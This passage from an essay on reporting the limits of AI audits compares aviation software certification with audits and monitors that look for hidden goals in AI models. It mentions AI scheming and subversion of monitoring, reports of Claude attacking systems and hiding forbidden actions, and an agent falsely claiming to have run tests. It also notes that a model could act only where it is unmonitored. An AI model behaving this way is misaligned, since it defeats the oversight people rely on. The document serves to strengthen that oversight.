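This calculation assumes that the auditors' findings are independent and that every behaviour is equally easy to find. If both auditors tend to find the same easy behaviours, they might have 9 in common. The estimated total would then be 13.3, and the search would look almost complete because they would have found 13 between them. Auditors with deliberately different tools may have too little overlap, which makes the estimate too high.

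A behaviour that neither auditor can detect has no effect on the estimate. Adding 20 such behaviours would raise the true total from 20 to 40 but leave the estimate at 20. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes the same weakness in methods that estimate models' accuracy from how often they agree, where errors that the models consistently share produce no disagreement. Capture-recapture is therefore least reliable for well-concealed behaviours, which are the ones a safety team most needs to count.

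## How should the remaining risk be reported?

An audit report should cover what the audit could have missed as well as what it found. Aviation has the strictest rules for this, because a regulator must decide how far to trust an analyser's clean report before an aircraft may carry passengers. AI companies, outside evaluators and governments have begun to write comparable reports on models, but few contain enough information for a reader to judge the remaining risk.

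### What aviation regulators give credit for

Regulators in the United States and Europe judge airliner software mainly against the standard DO-178C, which dates from 2011. It sorts software into levels by how much harm a failure could cause. A developer must meet 71 objectives for level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, and 26 for level D, where the effects would be minor. The developer earns "certification credit" when the regulator accepts its evidence towards an objective.

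A supplement called DO-333 lets developers earn some of this credit with mathematical analysis instead of reviews and tests. Their notation must have an exact mathematical meaning. They must justify the claim that their method is sound, and describe and justify every assumption, such as limits on input data.

The credit extends only to the objective that the analysis addresses, and DO-333 still requires tests on the aircraft's own type of computer.

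A companion document, DO-330, covers the tools. If engineers rely on a tool's output without checking it separately, they must "qualify" the tool by showing that it does what their project needs. The evidence they need depends on the damage a mistake could do. A program that generates flight code could insert a fault, so for level A software it has to meet the strictest of five tool levels, but an analyser can only miss a fault, so it usually has to meet the least strict. For the most critical software, the requirement rises by one level if engineers use the analyser's results to justify dropping other kinds of check.

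AI companies could adopt that last rule now. Before accepting a clean report on a model, a company would write down which other tests or safeguards the report will replace. If it will replace none, a weak audit does little harm. If the company plans to stop reviewing an agent's work because the audit was clean, it needs much better evidence that the audit works.

### What an outsider can check

The US standards agency, NIST, wrote the Ockham criteria so that outsiders could test whether an analyser deserves to be called sound. The toolmaker must claim that the analyser is sound. For at least one class of fault, the analyser must give a definite verdict, faulty or safe, on most of the places in a test program where the fault could occur, and every verdict must be correct.

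A warning that a line *may* be faulty doesn't count as a verdict, so an analyser that flags every line would fail. Frama-C, in which Cuoq and colleagues had found fifty bugs, later met the criteria, and so did Astrée. Outsiders looked for mistakes under published rules and found none. A rare bug could still have escaped the test, so this doesn't prove that either analyser is sound.

The criteria depend on being able to count the places where a fault could occur. For division by zero, these are the divisions in the program, which a computer can list. *What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes something similar for models and sets out eight requirements for audits of their internals. Among other things, experts in the field where the model will work must define the safety properties. Auditors must then find the circuits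 responsible, translate their explanations into the experts' terms, and estimate how much the translation covers. If developers then correct the model, somebody must verify that the correction lasts and has no side effects.

According to the paper, current methods fail two of the eight requirements: finding circuits automatically in large models and translating faithfully with measured coverage. The second may be harder to fix, because nobody can list the places in a model where a hidden goal could be. An auditor can count the neurons, prompts or transcripts examined, but examining 95 percent of the neurons does not mean finding 95 percent of the hidden goals. A report that gives such a figure should state what it is a percentage of. The detection rate on planted behaviours is a better guide to what an audit misses.

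### Claims, evidence and doubts

Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries often organise their evidence as an assurance case, called a safety case when the claim is about safety. It states the claim, the evidence, and the argument that connects the two. A good one also lists the doubts that could defeat the argument.

For the Airbus software, the claim could be that the program never divides by zero, and the evidence could be an Astrée run with no alarms. The argument is that Astrée is sound for this fault. The doubts include a sensor value outside its stated range, a compiler that alters the arithmetic, and a bug in Astrée itself. For each doubt, the engineers either give evidence that removes it or admit that it remains.

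Listing doubts doesn't help if nobody has to act on them. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case should have identified the danger. The people who prepared the safety case had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades, and they left about 40 percent of the hazards they listed marked as "open".

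Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for scheming, has proposed a similar structure for models. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the developers didn't intend. In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), evaluators work inside an AI company and try to verify or falsify its safety claims. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) then narrows the subject to subversion, which means attempts by a model to undermine its own or its successors' alignment and control mechanisms. A developer must be able to make four claims with confidence:

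1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it while the company was using the model internally.
4. Monitors would detect subversive reasoning.

These claims need different evidence. If an auditing agent finds nothing, that supports the second claim but provides little evidence about the first, which requires examining the training process. The third depends on the fourth, because a log with no recorded attempts is reassuring only if the monitors would have detected an attempt.

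monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, divide the question of monitoring into six further claims. The first is that monitors cover every setting in which the company uses its models internally, the second that they would detect a "rogue internal deployment" if one occurred, and the third that the monitors themselves can be trusted. The third matters because companies often build monitors from their own internal models, which may share the blind spots of the model they watch.

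Reporting coverage and capability separately makes it harder for a good figure for one to hide a weakness in the other. Suppose monitors run on 80 percent of a company's internal use (coverage) and catch 90 percent of the incidents there (capability). If incidents are spread evenly, the monitors catch 72 percent of all incidents. But a model that could tell where it was unmonitored might cause all its incidents in the other 20 percent, and the monitors would catch none.

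### How developers describe their monitors and audits

AI developers release most major models with a "system card" that describes the tests they ran. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 reported that none of the tested versions showed significant signs of systematic deception or coherent hidden goals. This careful wording limits the finding to those versions and to significant signs, but it doesn't let a reader work out how likely the tests were to reveal a hidden goal if one existed.

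In December 2026, Lindsey was more direct about Anthropic's white-box monitors, judging them not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. A safety team can conclude from this that the monitors should supplement other safeguards, but not how often they fail. Lindsey also describes growing demand for reports that explain why Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. In such an investigation the incident is already known, so a missed fault matters less than a false explanation.

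Some researchers doubt that interpretability could ever be the main defence. In *interpretability will not reliably find deceptive ai*, a researcher rejects their earlier view that it is the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. If such doubts are justified, readers of a white-box audit will always need to know what other safeguards the model has.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that starts with probes on the model's activations, followed by a model that reviews the agent's work, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and a human response. OpenAI tests this system on recorded incidents, which nobody planted, and on simulated attacks.

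Another part of Anthropic publishes actual rates. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude judges the safety of each conversation right after it replies. On the model Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. The method detects misuse by people rather than hidden behaviour in the model, but the paper's wording is a good example for audits.

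Those figures include the false-alarm rate and are reported with the model they apply to and the standard of comparison. The standard matters because the 78 percent is a share of what the stronger classifier flagged, not of all harmful conversations. If the classifier found only half of the harmful conversations, and self-assessment found none of the ones the classifier missed, the true detection rate would be 39 percent.

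The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. In its *Technical primer* (2026), AISI warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are "poorly understood". That is a fair description of the field, but a company should not describe its own monitor that way if it could measure how often the monitor detects planted behaviours.

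Any such rate will also go out of date. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) used AISI's pre-release tests of new models to track the properties that make models easy to monitor. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. A detection rate measured on last year's model may therefore be too high for this year's.

### Who will read the reports?

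Some readers will be evaluators working inside the companies. Anthropic has pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that their limits on access fall short of Altman's promise.

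Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project in which a team of six from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI. Apollo considers the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of this work essential. Apollo's reports will list the questions the team couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the removal affects its conclusions.

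Goodfire's interpretability researchers will write mainly for OpenAI's own staff, who want to find and repair faults during training. Such readers need the individual findings more than an overall verdict. An outsider deciding whether to trust the model also needs the detection rate.

External auditors will have a different job under the voluntary accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with the White House on 29 September 2026. An outside auditor or evaluator is to assess whether each company's controls are working, and an independent committee of the board is to receive the reports (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies have agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing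 their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

An auditor could truthfully report that a control is working even if it does little to reduce risk. For example, a monitor may run on every conversation, send its alarms to the right people and still miss half of all incidents. Board members without technical training could easily take "the controls are operating as intended" to mean "the model is safe". A useful report to the board would give the monitor's measured detection rate alongside the statement that it is running.

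These auditors do not yet have an equivalent of DO-178C that specifies what a report must contain. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least quarterly and a clear procedure for escalating serious findings. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) aims to help the industry develop practices that could later inform formal standards, but does not seek to impose them.

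### Rewriting "the audit found no hidden goals"

Suppose a company audits a coding agent that will work on its internal software, and plans to announce that "the audit found no hidden goals". This could be true even if the audit lasted only ten minutes, and it may lead readers to conclude that the agent has no hidden goals, which no current audit can establish. The statement below, for an invented audit, gives readers what they need to judge the result.

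| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Property | Whether the agent tries to weaken the monitoring or training of itself or another AI model, in a way that a reader can recognise in a transcript. |
| Scope | Version 3.1, with its standard instructions and tools, on tasks like 6,000 that we drew at random from the company's internal use in November. |
| Assumptions | The agent behaves in the audit as it does at work. Nobody trained it against the tools we used. |
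| Tools | An auditing agent with chat, text completion and an NLA, run 20 times. Two engineers reviewed every alarm. |
| Detection rate | The same procedure confirmed the behaviour in 20 of 40 copies of the model in which we had planted it, each in a different form. It wrongly confirmed it in 2 of 40 harmless copies. |
| Alarms | Nine on version 3.1. For six, the engineers reran the task 200 times and saw no attempt. Two were false claims about having run tests, which we report separately. One is unresolved: an NLA explanation mentioned avoiding a monitor, and no second method confirmed or contradicted it. |
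| Exclusions | Attempts that depend on a trigger missing from our sample, cooperation between agents, and tasks longer than eight hours. |
| Void if | Anyone changes the weights, instructions or tools, or trains the model against the audit. Otherwise the statement expires after three months. |

The first entry replaces "hidden goals" with a much narrower term, close to Apollo's definition of subversion. It would not cover a hidden goal of putting chocolate in recipes, for example. The narrower term is needed because the audit did not test for hidden goals in general, though the company may dislike giving up the broader phrase.

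The detection rate covers the whole procedure, including the engineers' review, because the same procedure produced the result for version 3.1. Forty copies give only rough estimates. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 34 to 66 percent for the detection rate and from about 1 to 17 percent for the false-alarm rate. The real uncertainty is larger, since natural attempts may not resemble planted ones.

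The company would probably be most tempted to leave the unresolved alarm out of the statement. Unlike an unresolved Astrée alarm, it leaves no gap in a proof, and the safety team may have no way to resolve it. The statement should therefore describe the alarm and let readers judge how much it matters.

Readers still need a probability. The measured rates match the earlier example, in which a clean report lowered a 10 percent prior to about 5.5 percent, but that figure doesn't account for the unresolved alarm. The company should publish both its prior and the resulting probability, because readers who see neither may assume that the risk is zero.

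External auditors could make such a statement much more convincing by planting the behaviours themselves and not telling the company which copies have them. The company then couldn't adjust its tools to the test cases or choose easy ones. This would also give the auditors under the White House accord a way to test whether a control works.

### Will anyone read the caveats?

One objection is that a busy executive will read only the first line. Experience with safety cases supports this. Haddon-Cave thought they had become too long and bureaucratic, and recommended making them succinct and easy to understand. A company might also prefer a long list of exclusions, because it offers legal protection without drawing attention to any particular risk.

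Putting numbers where people will see them can help them make better choices. Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch tested a one-page "drug facts box", a table of a medicine's benefits and side effects, in two randomised trials published in 2009. In one, 68 percent of people who saw the boxes chose the more effective of two heartburn drugs, compared with 31 percent of those who saw the drugs' ordinary advertisements. These people were choosing for themselves and had no financial interest in either drug, so the effect might be weaker on an executive who wants to release a model.

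Companies can also turn some caveats into controls, so nobody has to remember them. The software that starts the agent can block any version whose weights, instructions or tools differ from those audited. It can stop each task after eight hours and prevent the agent from communicating with other agents. When the statement expires, it can switch the agent off until somebody renews the audit. Companies can't enforce every caveat this way because, for example, they can't block triggers that were missing from their sample without a list of them.

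The first line still has to be accurate on its own, because people will quote it without the table. For the invented audit, it could read, "Using a procedure that missed half of the planted cases, we confirmed no attempt by version 3.1 to weaken its monitoring or training, but one alarm is unresolved." Putting the miss rate first makes it harder to quote the good news alone.
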